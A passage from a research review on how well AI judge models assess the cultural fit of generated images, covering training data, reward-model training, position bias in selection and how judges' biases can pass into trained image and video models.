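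| CLIP filter, compared with unfiltered English data | −1.1 points | +9.2 points | +1.8 points |
| Seven rare languages raised from 0.8% to 7% of the data | +0.7 points | −1.2 points | −0.2 points |

Most of the cultural gain from more data, and most of the damage from the CLIP filter, was in locating photos, which is different from what a judge needs to do. A judge could work out from the buildings and plants that a picture shows Kerala without being able to tell whether the saree in it is right. The damage also depends on the filter. A second filter, which Wang and colleagues trained on web data, raised the error rate on landmarks from 44% to 70% but slightly reduced it on household items.

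The result for rare languages is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. With 100 billion pairs, increasing the share of rare-language data cut the error rate for matching images with captions in those languages from 75% to 70%, but hardly changed the cultural average. With the smaller datasets, the cultural average got slightly worse.

These models match images with texts, whereas most current judges write their verdicts. Wang and colleagues therefore used some of their models as the visual part of PaliGemma, a vision-language model that generates text. Training on larger datasets did not consistently improve the results. On a test of reasoning about images chosen by speakers of five languages, accuracy was between 76% and 77% whether the visual part was trained on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion image-text pairs. Few of the other tests concerned culture, so these results don't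 rule out a benefit, but a gain in recognition may not carry over to a model that writes verdicts.

### The language of the text model

A vision-language model also learns about cultures from text without images. To test the effect of that text, *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares vision-language models built on two language models of the same size, Llama 2 and Baichuan2. Each language model had learned from 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), mostly English for Llama 2 and a balanced mix of English and Chinese for Baichuan2. The researchers connected both to the same version of CLIP using the same captioned images, so any difference between the resulting models had to come from the language models.

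One of their tests is close to a judging task. It uses artworks for which English-speaking and Chinese-speaking annotators named the emotion they felt. On some works, most of one group named a positive emotion and most of the other a negative one. For these works, the table shows each model's score against the English speakers' answers divided by its score against the Chinese speakers' answers. A ratio of 1 means the model matched both groups equally well.

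| Language model | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.45 | 2.47 |
| Baichuan2 | 2.71 | 1.23 |

Baichuan2 leaned less toward the English speakers than Llama 2 did, even when the prompt was in English, and a Chinese prompt had a larger effect on it. The same pattern appeared when the models answered factual questions about photos. With Chinese prompts, the ratio of accuracy on Western photos to accuracy on Chinese ones was 1.50 for Llama 2 and 1.17 for Baichuan2. The text a model learns from can therefore affect how it interprets pictures.

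The comparison is limited because Llama 2 and Baichuan2 come from different companies and differ in more than their language mix. A ratio can also fall because a model gets worse at matching English speakers, and the ratio does not show how often the model matched either group. The models also named emotions rather than scoring quality.

Adding Chinese captions at the later stage, when the researchers connected the language model to CLIP, did not have the same effect. With Baichuan2 and English prompts, replacing half of the English captions with Chinese ones raised the ratio on the disputed artworks from 2.71 to 5.50. Training on captions in both languages seems to have tied each language more closely to its speakers' point of view. That might suit someone who wants a judge to switch perspectives, but it would make the judgments depend more on the prompt's language. In VOIR DIRE, the 2026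 benchmark of American and Chinese pictures, the prompt's language made little difference to newer judges.

### Do American and Chinese judges differ?

If training data gave judges the tastes of their developer's country, each judge's ratings should be closer to those of raters from that country. In 2026, Lee and colleagues compared three judges from US developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) with three from Chinese developers (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). They measured each judge's lean as its error against the American raters minus its error against the Chinese raters. On average, the US-made judges leaned toward the Chinese raters by only 0.10 points less than the Chinese-made judges did. By comparison, they estimated the effect of persona prompts at about 0.5 points.

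All six judges leaned toward the Chinese raters on the Chinese pictures:

| Judges | Error against American raters | Error against Chinese raters | Lean toward Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| From US developers | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| From Chinese developers | 1.92 | 0.88 | 1.04 |

The difference here is 0.30 points, three times the overall figure. Every judge rated every picture with the same prompts, so on the American pictures the US-made judges must have leaned about 0.1 points less toward the American raters than the Chinese-made ones did. GLM-5 came closest to the American raters on those pictures, with an error of 0.59, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.61.

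The judges did not score Chinese pictures as Americans do. This is evidence against a simple Western bias, which would make such scores likely, especially from American judges. But it does not show that the judges know Chinese culture well, because generous scoring alone would bring them closer to the Chinese raters, who gave higher scores to most of the contested items. The lean toward the Chinese raters was also slightly stronger for Chinese subjects that outsiders were less likely to understand (a tilt of −0.44, compared with −0.38 for more familiar ones), as one would expect if judges are lenient about things they do not recognize.

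A developer's country is also a weak proxy for a model's training data. Basu and colleagues studied English-captioned datasets and list China's Qwen-VL among the models whose developers used datasets of this kind, so an American and a Chinese model may have learned from many of the same images. The developer's country may also affect who rates a model's answers during training and what the company rewards. Lee and colleagues had no access to the six judges' training data or rater pools and do not attribute the difference to either.

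With only three judges per country, a single unusual model could also account for much of the difference. Lee and colleagues report the difference as highly significant, but their test allows for variation between pictures but not between developers. When measured by correlation with the two groups of raters, the difference was not significant.

### Poor eyesight, generous scores and narrow rater pools

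Some errors probably have more to do with vision than with culture. In Johnson and colleagues' study, many of the criteria that GPT-4o applied badly concerned shape or spatial arrangement. Its percentage agreement with the researcher was similar for the two British objects and the four Indian ones, and the kappas overlapped. If a lack of non-Western data were the main problem, GPT-4o should have done clearly better on the British objects. However, braille notetakers may be rare in training data too, so we can learn little from the comparison about rare objects in general.

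The NormViz test of local norms provides stronger evidence. GPT-5.2's success rate doubled when a written description replaced the picture, but the model still got more than half of the pairs wrong. Problems with vision therefore explain many of the errors, but not all.

Poor data can contribute to poor vision. A model learns to detect the details that help it match images with captions, and few captions are likely to describe the arrangement of braille dots. But more data cannot restore details lost when a model shrinks an image. Pouget and colleagues used images of 256 by 256 pixels, and Wang and colleagues used 224 by 224, so their experiments could not show how well a model trained on more local data would judge fine details at full resolution.

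Judges may avoid low scores because developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, which could discourage criticism. Lee and colleagues found that low scores were rare among judges from both countries, which fits this explanation, but they did not test the cause. Leniency could explain the low correlations on CulturalFrames only if it also led judges to give mediocre and terrible pictures similar scores. However, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B were stricter than people when comparing advice with a written norm, so leniency may be more common when a judge has no clear standard to apply.

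A different problem would be plausible if most preference raters came from a few countries. A model could learn what a Chinese convenience store sells and why people like it, then learn from those raters' preferences to score the food low. It would answer factual questions correctly but still disagree with local raters. The VOIR DIRE results do not show a general preference for American taste, but they cover only two countries, and the judges' generous scoring could hide such a preference.

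### Experiments that could separate the causes

Several of these causes may operate at once. To separate them, researchers would have to change one at a time and compare the judge's scores with local raters' scores after each change.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little local data | The pretraining data, with all later training the same | Agreement rises most for rare objects and customs, even when a description replaces the picture |
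| Poor vision | The image resolution, or a description in place of the picture | Agreement rises for fine details, whichever culture the picture shows |
| Training toward positive ratings | The stage of training, by testing the same model before and after it | Low scores become rarer for familiar and unfamiliar subjects alike |
| A narrow pool of preference raters | The raters' country, with the same pictures to compare | Scores move toward the new raters while factual answers stay the same |

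The first experiment would need the most computation. Each of the models that Pouget and colleagues trained took about 40,000 core-hours on Google's specialized chips, and none of them could write a verdict. Switching datasets late in training had a large effect on those models, so a version that needs less computation might continue training an existing open model on local images and texts. A second copy of that model would need the same amount of extra training on ordinary web data, because otherwise a better match with local raters might only show that more training helps.

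## Can a judge be trained to agree with local raters?

Researchers can train a model on many human judgments so that its verdicts match them, instead of changing what it learns from the web. In four recent studies, small judges trained on preferences matched or beat much larger models. But only two of the studies tested their judges against local people's ratings, and in one of those the training and test data may have overlapped.

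### Learning from pairs

A reward model usually learns from pairs of outputs for the same prompt, where people preferred one (c) and rejected the other (r). From their scores, s_c and s_r, the Bradley-Terry model estimates the probability σ(s_c − s_r) that people prefer c. Training reduces the pairwise loss:

loss = −ln σ(s_c − s_r), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* gives an example with two pictures of children playing taiko drums at a Japanese summer festival. In the rejected picture, the sticks don't hit the drums. A trained reward model scored the preferred picture 1.14 and the rejected one 0.44. The difference is 0.70, so σ is 0.67 and the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.40. If the scores were reversed, σ would be 0.33 and the loss 1.10. Training would then push the two scores twice as hard, because the push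 is proportional to 1 − σ.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both wouldn't change it. The scores therefore rank pictures but don't show whether a picture is acceptable. A developer who wants to filter out bad pictures still needs local ratings to choose a cut-off.

The pair also doesn't include the reason people rejected a picture. The model has to infer from many pairs that the drumsticks matter, and it may learn to rely on something else the preferred pictures share.

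### Preference training without cultural data

UnifiedReward, one of the two best judges of fit on CulturalFrames in 2025, is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further on human preferences and scores for varied images and texts. This training did not target culture. The table shows the rank correlations Nayak and colleagues found between each model's scores and local people's ratings.

| Question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UnifiedReward |
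|---|---|---|
| Fit with the prompt | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Image quality | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Overall score | 0.14 | 0.28 |

If these correlations are with single ratings, general training closed two-thirds of the gap between the base model and another local rater (0.38) on fit.

One explanation for the gains is that the base model already had relevant knowledge but did not use it well when scoring. Another is that UnifiedReward became better at checking what the prompt states, since half of the low fit scores concerned only explicit elements. The gains were similar for all three questions, which suggests a general improvement in scoring. Measuring the gains separately for pictures with only implicit problems would show whether the improvement extends to unstated expectations.

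Preference training doesn't always help this much. HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences, did relatively poorly on the overall score. Nayak and colleagues suggest its training data covered too few kinds of raters and prompts, but CLIP is also a weaker starting point than a full vision-language model.

### Training on local people's ratings

In July 2026, Chang and Chen trained a judge on the CulturalFrames ratings. They started from Phi-3.5-vision, a model with 4.2 billion parameters, and gave it a fixed instruction to consider unstated cultural context, including family, greetings, dining, religion and festivals. The judge outputs a single number instead of a written verdict. To produce it, an added module compares the model's final summary of the prompt and picture with early visual features, and gives the most relevant features the most weight. This is meant to recover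 small details, such as utensils, that later processing may blur.

Chang and Chen split 3,323 pairs of pictures into about 70% for training, 15% for choosing the best version of the model and 15% for the final test. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the picture people preferred, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Pearson correlation with human scores |
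|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6% | 0.08 |
| PickScore | 68.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 0.41 |
| VQAScore | 76.8% | 0.43 |
| Trained judge without the added module | 81.1% | 0.47 |
| Full trained judge | 83.5% | 0.53 |

The module added only 2.4 points, so most of the 11-point lead over GPT-4o probably came from training on this kind of data. Chang and Chen acknowledge that their judge may lead partly because nobody had adapted the other judges to these pairs. Accuracy fell to 74.7% when they removed the cultural instruction, but they removed it only after training. The judge may therefore have done worse because the input was unfamiliar, not because the instruction's cultural content matters.

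They also removed about 9% of the pairs because people had given both pictures similar scores. This made the test easier, but probably only slightly. If the judge were right on half of the missing pairs, its overall accuracy would fall from 83.5% to about 80% (0.91 × 83.5 + 0.09 × 50), and the other judges would lose accuracy on those pairs too. Removing the pairs has a bigger effect on what the result means, because the test leaves out the close calls a developer faces when choosing between two good pictures.

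Overlap between training and test data could matter more. Chang and Chen do not say whether they kept prompts or countries separate when dividing the pairs. A prompt with pictures from three models can produce three pairs. If they divided pairs at random and one of these three was in the test data, there would be a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) that at least one of the other two was in the training data. Any two of these pairs share a picture, so the judge would have learned something about how people rated one of the test pictures.

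Even if training and test prompts were kept separate, a judge could get many pairs right just by recognizing the style of GPT-Image, whose pictures people rated highest for fit. Testing the judge on pictures from a new text-to-image model, for prompts from a country left out of training, would rule out both this shortcut and the problem of repeated prompts.

### Reward models for text and their shortcuts

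*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a text benchmark that groups ten cultures by language and covers four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language such as idioms. For each of 8,576 prompts, a judge has to pick the one correct answer out of four. In one item about Chinese etiquette, the correct answer explains that a tip can be demeaning because it is something a superior gives to an inferior. Two of the wrong answers describe tipping as a normal sign of appreciation.

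Language models that write out a verdict took seven of the top ten places. Qwen3-235B came first with 76.5%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 75.9%. The best model that outputs only a score, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came fifth with 73.0%. Judges did best on safety and worst on values.

Qwen3-235B scored 83.4% on the German items but only 71.5% on the English ones. Zhang and colleagues had dropped prompts that two older models, Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, both got right, which may explain the gap. If those models were better at English, this would have removed more of the easy prompts in English than in German. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which cultures judges handle best.

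The benchmark measures agreement with written references more than with local people. Language models wrote the correct answers using material about the right culture, and many of the wrong answers using material about another culture. Student annotators checked a sample using the references and back-translations. They agreed with each other 72% of the time on whether the correct answers were culturally appropriate, and 81% on whether the wrong answers were false.

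Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models respond to an answer's cultural content or to its surface features. They took 300 correct answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures and changed each in four ways:

- They reversed the central idea but kept the cultural label, so that Chinese people valued individualism instead of collectivism.
- They removed the label, changing "Chinese people" to "people".
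- They translated the answer into a language other than the prompt's.
- They rephrased it without changing the meaning.

A good judge's score should change most when the central idea changes. Only three of the ten reward models tested met this standard, and those three were also among the highest-scoring on CARB. The other seven models' scores depended more on the surface changes.

Some of those reactions are reasonable, though. A Spanish answer to a Chinese question is less useful to most people who would ask it, and an answer that no longer mentions China is less clear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points. Of the three surface changes, rephrasing is the fairest test, and it had the least effect.

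### Writing criteria before the verdict

Zhang and colleagues developed a training method called Think-as-Locals to reduce the reliance on surface features. The judge receives two answers, writes weighted criteria for comparing them, applies the criteria and picks a winner. During training, it writes eight judgments for each pair. Each judgment receives a reward of +1 if it picks the right answer and −1 if it doesn't. A second reward depends on how much the written reasoning raised the model's probability of giving the right verdict. Training makes the judgments with above-average rewards more likely.

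The table shows accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB and of M-RewardBench, a translated test of general judging ability. RM-R1 is another judge that reasons before giving a verdict.

| Judge | CARB | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 77.1% |
| RM-R1 7B, original | 54.6% | 77.8% |
| RM-R1 7B, retrained on comparable data | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| Think-as-Locals 7B | 78.8% | 80.4% |
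| Qwen3-235B, no extra training | 76.0% | 92.3% |
| Think-as-Locals 32B | 84.3% | 89.5% |

The 7-billion-parameter version of Think-as-Locals beat Qwen3-235B on CARB, and its training data seems to be the main reason. Similar data raised RM-R1's accuracy by 21 points, to within about 3 points of Think-as-Locals. Of the roughly 34,700 training pairs, 15,459 came from the same process that produced CARB. A judge could learn from these pairs to recognize an answer based on the wrong country's customs. That skill is useful, but it would not help the judge assess a Javanese story that uses jasmine as a sign of peace, because the story borrows nothing from another country.

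Another 11,865 pairs came from CARE, a dataset in which native annotators rated answers from 1 to 10. Testing the judge on new ratings from those annotators would have shown more directly whether it agrees with local people.

The criteria don't necessarily reflect local thinking either. In one published example, the question is whether Chinese guests usually arrive on time or slightly late. The original Qwen2.5-7B chose "slightly late", while the trained judge correctly chose "on time". Its criteria were accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%), which would suit a question about any country. The improvement came from knowing the custom or from having learned to recognize the benchmark's correct answers.

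### Do better scores lead to better models?

Developers use reward models to choose among other models' answers and to train those models, so a benchmark is more useful if it predicts how well a reward model does at both. Zhang and colleagues had 20 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from four language models. They compared the reward models' ranking on CARB with the quality of the chosen answers on three cultural tests. The rank correlations were between 0.34 and 0.83 for CARB, and between 0.02 and 0.41 for M-RewardBench.

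GPT-4o graded the answers in two of those tests and had helped write CARB's questions, so its preferences could have raised the correlations. But the third test has fixed correct answers, and its correlations with CARB were still between 0.61 and 0.77. CARB therefore seems to measure something useful about cultural knowledge that general benchmarks miss.

They also used 17 reward models to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward models' CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the trained copies' cultural scores, while their M-RewardBench scores accounted for less than 10%. GPT-4o graded the copies' answers too, but relying on it is less of a concern because its ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native annotators in a separate check.

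### Norms left unstated

CARB's prompts are direct questions about a culture. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for situations where the relevant norm is not mentioned. In one example, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell present, and the appropriate response is to open it in front of them. The general reward models in the example preferred thanking everyone warmly and opening it later at home, which sounds just as polite.

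The researchers collected 1,636 norms from three existing datasets. GPT-5.5 turned each into up to three situations, for example by varying the place and the relationship between the people. One copy of the model then tried to infer the right action without seeing the norm, and another checked that the situation contained enough clues without revealing the norm. This produced 4,192 situations from 19 cultures, and 222 of these situations became a test called NormCompass.

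Several language models wrote responses to the training situations. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the norm, scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the scores to form pairs of responses. They then trained two reward models, based on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on these pairs with the pairwise loss. These judges receive the culture, the situation and the response, but not the norm. The training is meant to give a small judge some of the benefit of a written norm without anyone having to supply one when the judge is used.

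In the main test, published in September 2026, each judge picked the best of 16 responses from the same language model. The table shows the average quality of the responses chosen from six models.

| Judge | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| Best general reward model on each test | 3.83 | 56.2 |
| CRISP, 0.6 billion parameters | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.2 |

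The NormCompass result is hard to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the training preferences and the test scores. CRISP may have learned that model's particular preferences as well as the norms. CultureForest is better evidence because it has its own grading system. All seven general reward models did slightly worse on it than random choice, while both versions of CRISP did better. But the test covers only cultures in CRISP's training data, and it also grades responses against written norms.

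Yuan and colleagues then used the larger CRISP model to train other models. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 3.27 to 3.69 on NormCompass, but only from 56.2 to 57.6 on CultureForest. Qwen3-8B's CultureForest score did not change. Training Qwen3-4B with a general reward model instead raised its NormCompass score to 3.52 but cut its CultureForest score to 24.0, a drop that a developer who checked only NormCompass would have missed.

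Human judgments had a small role. Two annotators scored 100 responses with the norm in front of them. Yuan and colleagues do not describe the annotators' backgrounds. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 between the two annotators and 0.73 between the annotators and GPT-5.6 Sol. As in the earlier studies with written norms, this agreement does not show that local people would accept the norms.

### Beyond the training data

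| Judge | Source of the training preferences | Reference in the main test | Overlap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | People's judgments of general material | Local people's ratings | No cultural focus in training |
| Chang and Chen's judge | Local people's ratings | Local people's ratings | Same text-to-image models, possibly the same prompts |
| Think-as-Locals | Partly native annotators, partly CARB's own process | Answers based on written references | Same way of producing many of the answers |
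| CRISP | GPT-5.6 Sol with a written norm | GPT-5.6 Sol with a written norm | Same cultures and grader, different norms |

None of these studies trained a judge on some cultures and tested it on others using local people's ratings. UnifiedReward comes closest, and its results suggest that some judging skill carries over. Cultural facts are less likely to carry over. Ratings from India might train a judge to pay attention to ritual objects, but not teach it which objects belong at a wedding in Ethiopia. Chang and Chen acknowledge that their judge's understanding of rare objects is limited by the underlying model's existing knowledge.

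A trained judge's scores also depend on the mix of people who supplied the preferences. If a share p of raters prefers picture A to picture B, the difference in scores that minimizes the average loss is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose all the Chinese raters prefer a picture of convenience-store food and all the American raters prefer the alternative. With equal numbers of each, the best difference is zero, so the judge learns to score the pictures equally even though every rater has a preference. With nine Chinese raters and one American, the best difference is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the judge learns to score the Chinese raters' choice much higher. Giving the judge the rater's group as an input would let it learn separate scores, but only for groups with enough ratings.

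The results may not carry over to other tasks either. The two text studies did not test their judges on images, and picking the better of two answers is easier than finding every error in one. A judge also can't learn from a pair about something that both pictures lack. If no wedding picture in the training data includes a sacred fire, the judge can learn which picture people disliked less, but not that both lacked the fire. Pairs like those in NormViz, which differ in one culturally relevant detail and have labels that local annotators confirmed, would be better suited to teaching this.

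## What happens when the judge chooses what people see?

A text-to-image system can make several pictures for one prompt and have a judge choose which one to show. An error by the judge matters only if it changes the choice. A judge that scores every picture one point too high still chooses the same one. But a judge's scores may correlate with people's ratings across a dataset mainly because some prompts are harder than others. Such a judge may still fail to find the best of four pictures for a single prompt.

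In *When the Judge Acts* (October 2026), Huichan Seo therefore measured the choices themselves, using pictures and human ratings from CulturalFrames, the ten-country dataset by Nayak and colleagues.

### Selection regret

Selection regret is the difference between the best available picture and the one the judge chose. If h is a picture's average human rating for how well it fits the prompt, from 0 to 1, then

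regret = h(best) − h(chosen)

gain over random = h(chosen) − average h of all the candidates

One prompt asked for a "Chilean family lunch, children eagerly finishing homemade pastel de choclo" (pastel de choclo is a corn pie). People rated the three candidate pictures 0.00, 0.50 and 0.83, for an average of 0.44. Seo showed the pictures in three orders to Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Each time, it chose the picture shown first.

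| Rating of the picture shown first | Regret | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.83 | −0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | +0.06 |
| 0.83 | 0 | +0.39 |

The gains average out to zero, so on this prompt the judge did no better than a random choice.

Regret somewhat overstates how much a judge could improve. Each picture has only a few ratings, so the top-rated one may rank first partly by luck. Gain over random avoids this problem because the judge chooses without the ratings.

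### How well the judges chose

The main test used 300 prompts, 30 for each country, with three or four pictures per prompt. The judge was told to consider both stated and implied expectations and not to favor a picture for having more cultural symbols. It was not given the names of the text-to-image models. Seo repeated every choice with the pictures in three orders, rotating their positions. The table shows results for the first order, except for CLIP, which scores each picture separately, so order cannot affect it.

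| Selector | Gain over random | Regret | Chose a below-average picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | −0.073 | 0.270 | 60% |
| Random choice | 0 | 0.199 | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.039 | 0.160 | 36% |
| CLIP | 0.069 | 0.130 | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.097 | 0.102 | 24% |
| Always the top-rated picture | 0.199 | 0 | 0% |

The 4B judge achieved about a fifth of the possible gain and the 8B judge about half. The main difference between them was position bias. The 4B judge chose the first picture in 49% of calls, compared with 28% by chance, and reordering the pictures changed its choice on 60% of prompts. The bias remained when Seo simplified the answer format or replaced the pictures' letter labels with arbitrary codes. The 8B judge chose the first picture 27% of the time, almost exactly the chance rate.

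The pictures' content still affected the 4B judge's choices. It chose GPT-Image's pictures 87% of the time when they came first and 27% when they came fourth. For Flux, whose pictures people rated lowest, the figures were 22% and 0%.

CLIP's good result is surprising because CLIPScore correlates so weakly with people's ratings of cultural images. Choosing may be easier for CLIP because it only has to compare pictures made for the same prompt. But always choosing GPT-Image's pictures, which were available for 295 of the 300 prompts, would have gained about 0.12, more than any selector in the table. A selector could therefore do well just by recognizing that model's style.

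### When agreement is a useful check

A developer could show the judge the same pictures in several orders and accept its choice only if it picks the same picture every time. A judge that always chooses the first picture would fail this check.

| Judge | Prompts with the same choice in all three orders | Gain on those prompts | Gain on the other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40% | 0.141 | −0.030 |
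| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% | 0.118 | 0.068 |

For the 4B judge, the check separated good choices from bad ones. The pictures for the prompts it kept differed more in quality, which left more room for error, so the result was not due to keeping easy prompts.

The 8B judge's choices were still clearly better than random when they failed the check. This judge had no preferred position, so it may often have changed its choice because two pictures were about equally good. Showing a random picture whenever the check failed would raise the gain over all prompts from 0.039 to 0.057 for the 4B judge, but lower it from 0.097 to 0.067 for the 8B judge. For the 4B judge, taking the most frequent choice across the three orders worked better still, with a gain of 0.065, and always produced an answer.

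Agreement between two judges can be misleading. SmolVLM2-2.2B chose one of the first two pictures 93% of the time, so it often agreed with the 4B judge only because both favored early positions. The 4B judge's gain was −0.060 on the 59 prompts where they agreed and 0.064 where they disagreed. Agreement with CLIP was a much better sign of a gain, which was 0.099 where CLIP and the 4B judge agreed and −0.018 where they disagreed.

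A second judge is therefore useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, which may be hard to arrange for cultural errors. All six judges that Lee and colleagues tested leaned toward the Chinese raters on Chinese pictures, so comparing the judges with each other would not have revealed the lean. Changing the order would not have revealed it either.

### Missing details and stereotypes

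The table shows how the share of raters who reported a missing element or a stereotype changed compared with random choice, in percentage points.

| Selector | Stated element missing | Unstated element missing | Stereotype (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, first order | −5.6 | −3.4 | +2.3 (0.2 to 4.5) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, most frequent choice | −9.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 (−1.3 to 2.7) |
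| CLIP | −11.3 | +0.3 | +2.6 (0.6 to 4.6) |

CLIP was best at avoiding pictures that left out something in the prompt, but it did not reduce complaints about unstated elements. The 4B judge reduced both problems. A developer who looked only at the overall gain would prefer CLIP and miss this difference.

The increase in stereotypes with the 4B judge, from 12.5% to 14.8%, is uncertain because the interval included zero (−0.2 to 5.1 points) after Seo adjusted for testing three kinds of error. Position bias may have caused the increase. Most of it came from pictures by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which had the highest stereotype ratings. The judge chose that model's pictures on 41% of prompts in the first order, but on only 18% across all three orders, which is below chance. The first order usually put the same model's picture first, and these figures suggest that model was Stable Diffusion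 3.5 Large.

The 8B judge's increase was 1.6 points (−0.4 to 3.6), which is compatible with no increase or with one as large as the 4B judge's. CLIP's increase depended on the version, and a smaller version showed almost none.

All these results come from one dataset and from small open models tested on shrunken images. Seo added the CLIP and 8B comparisons after seeing the main results. A leading proprietary judge might need a different check.

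### Filtering with a cut-off

Some systems instead use a judge as a filter, removing every picture that scores below a fixed level.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) tested this with two disability organizations in Kenya, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature, and a third in the United States for little people. A leader chosen by each community rated up to 300 generated pictures from 1 to 5 on how well they represented it. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the vision-language model Phi-4-Multimodal on each leader's ratings. They tested the copies on pictures generated from new prompts and removed any picture that the copy scored below 4.

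| Judge | Bad pictures kept (leader's rating 1–2) | Good pictures kept (leader's rating 4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| Trained on the leader's ratings | 20–50% | 69–90% |

A stricter cut-off would not have helped the untrained judge, because its ranking of the pictures showed no agreement with the leaders' rankings (Kendall's tau between −0.06 and 0). The trained judges agreed with the leaders more (tau of 0.22 to 0.50) but still accepted a fifth to a half of the bad pictures. Each community's training and test ratings came from the same person, so the study shows that a judge can learn one representative's standards, but other members might have different ones.

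### Does a judge's lean pass into the models it trains?

A judge that selects pictures can only choose from what a text-to-image model has already made, but training the model on the judge's scores can change what it makes. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's cultural lean enters the next training cycle this way, but they did not test it.

A judge's small preference for stereotyped pictures could grow into a large bias if a model is repeatedly trained on the judge's choices. Suppose half of a model's pictures of a festival are stereotyped. The judge compares random pairs, and when only one picture is stereotyped, the judge chooses it 60% of the time. A quarter of the pairs contain two stereotyped pictures and half contain one, so the stereotyped share of the chosen pictures is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55%. If the model learned to imitate the chosen pictures exactly and the process continued,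 the share would reach about 89% after ten rounds. Developers can reduce this drift by keeping the trained model close to the original.

The most direct evidence concerns gender. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built one reward model to score images of men higher and another to score images of women higher, with activity and ethnicity held constant. They used each of these, and each of three existing reward models, to train a separate copy of the same video model. The test prompts described people doing 42 everyday activities without mentioning gender. The percentages below are calculated from the published gender scores.

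| Reward model used in training | Its own preference | Men in the resulting videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Built to prefer men | Men | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | Women | 65% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | Women, slightly | 61% |
| PickScore | Women, slightly | 69% |

The video model shifted toward the reward model's preference in all five cases, but the size of the shift was less predictable. HPSv2.1 only slightly preferred women, but it moved the video model further than the reward model built to prefer them did.

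The results for ethnicity were mixed. When the prompt used only the word "person", about 89% of the people in the original model's videos were White, and the share was between 87% and 93% after training with the existing reward models. (These shares assume that the published scores compare each group with an even split among the groups that appeared.) The reward models' ethnic preferences were small, and the video models did not consistently reflect them. For example, HPSv2.1 slightly favored Latino people, but none were recognizable in the videos made after training with it.

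Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced a preference for attractive faces from people to reward models to generated images. In a study with 47 participants, people tended to rank images higher when they found the faces more attractive, even when comparing real photographs. Attractiveness was the facial attribute most strongly correlated with scores from four of the five preference-trained reward models they tested. When they trained two image models with reward-model scores, the generated faces became more attractive, younger and more female.

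This test comes closest to showing how raters' taste could reach a trained model. But it was about faces, and it measured attractiveness with an automatic classifier trained on labeled celebrity photographs. People in another country might not agree with those labels.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a stronger racial effect without training the image model. They started with pictures of people of different races, made from prompts that did not mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which the model builds a picture to raise the picture's reward score. Afterward, an automatic classifier labeled 76% of the non-White subjects as White with ImageReward and 89% with HPS. The experiment shows which changes these reward models score higher, and training on the same scores could push a model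 toward making them. However, the classifier used CLIP, and HPS is a version of CLIP, so some of the changes might be less obvious to a person.

Changing the raters might not remove every bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models for text have different values when they start from different language models, even if they are trained on the same preference data.

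For text, there is also evidence about cultural judgments. Zhang and colleagues found a link between reward models' CARB scores and the cultural scores of the models they trained. Yuan and colleagues found that the general reward model that sharply lowered Qwen3-4B's score on CultureForest also lowered Qwen3-8B's, from 60.1 to 29.4. Yet Qwen3-4B's score on a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge rose from 73.1 to 76.7, so the smaller model had evidently not lost its knowledge. The training may have taught it to ignore norms when giving advice, or to answer in a format that the grader could not read. Yuan and colleagues attribute a much smaller drop in another of their experiments on the same test to formatting.

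None of these experiments trained an image model using a judge with a measured cultural bias and then had local people rate the new pictures. It is plausible that image models would pick up a judge's cultural preferences as they do its gender preferences, but this is still an inference. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen trained a judge on CulturalFrames ratings but did not use it to train an image model. Their judge would suit such a test.

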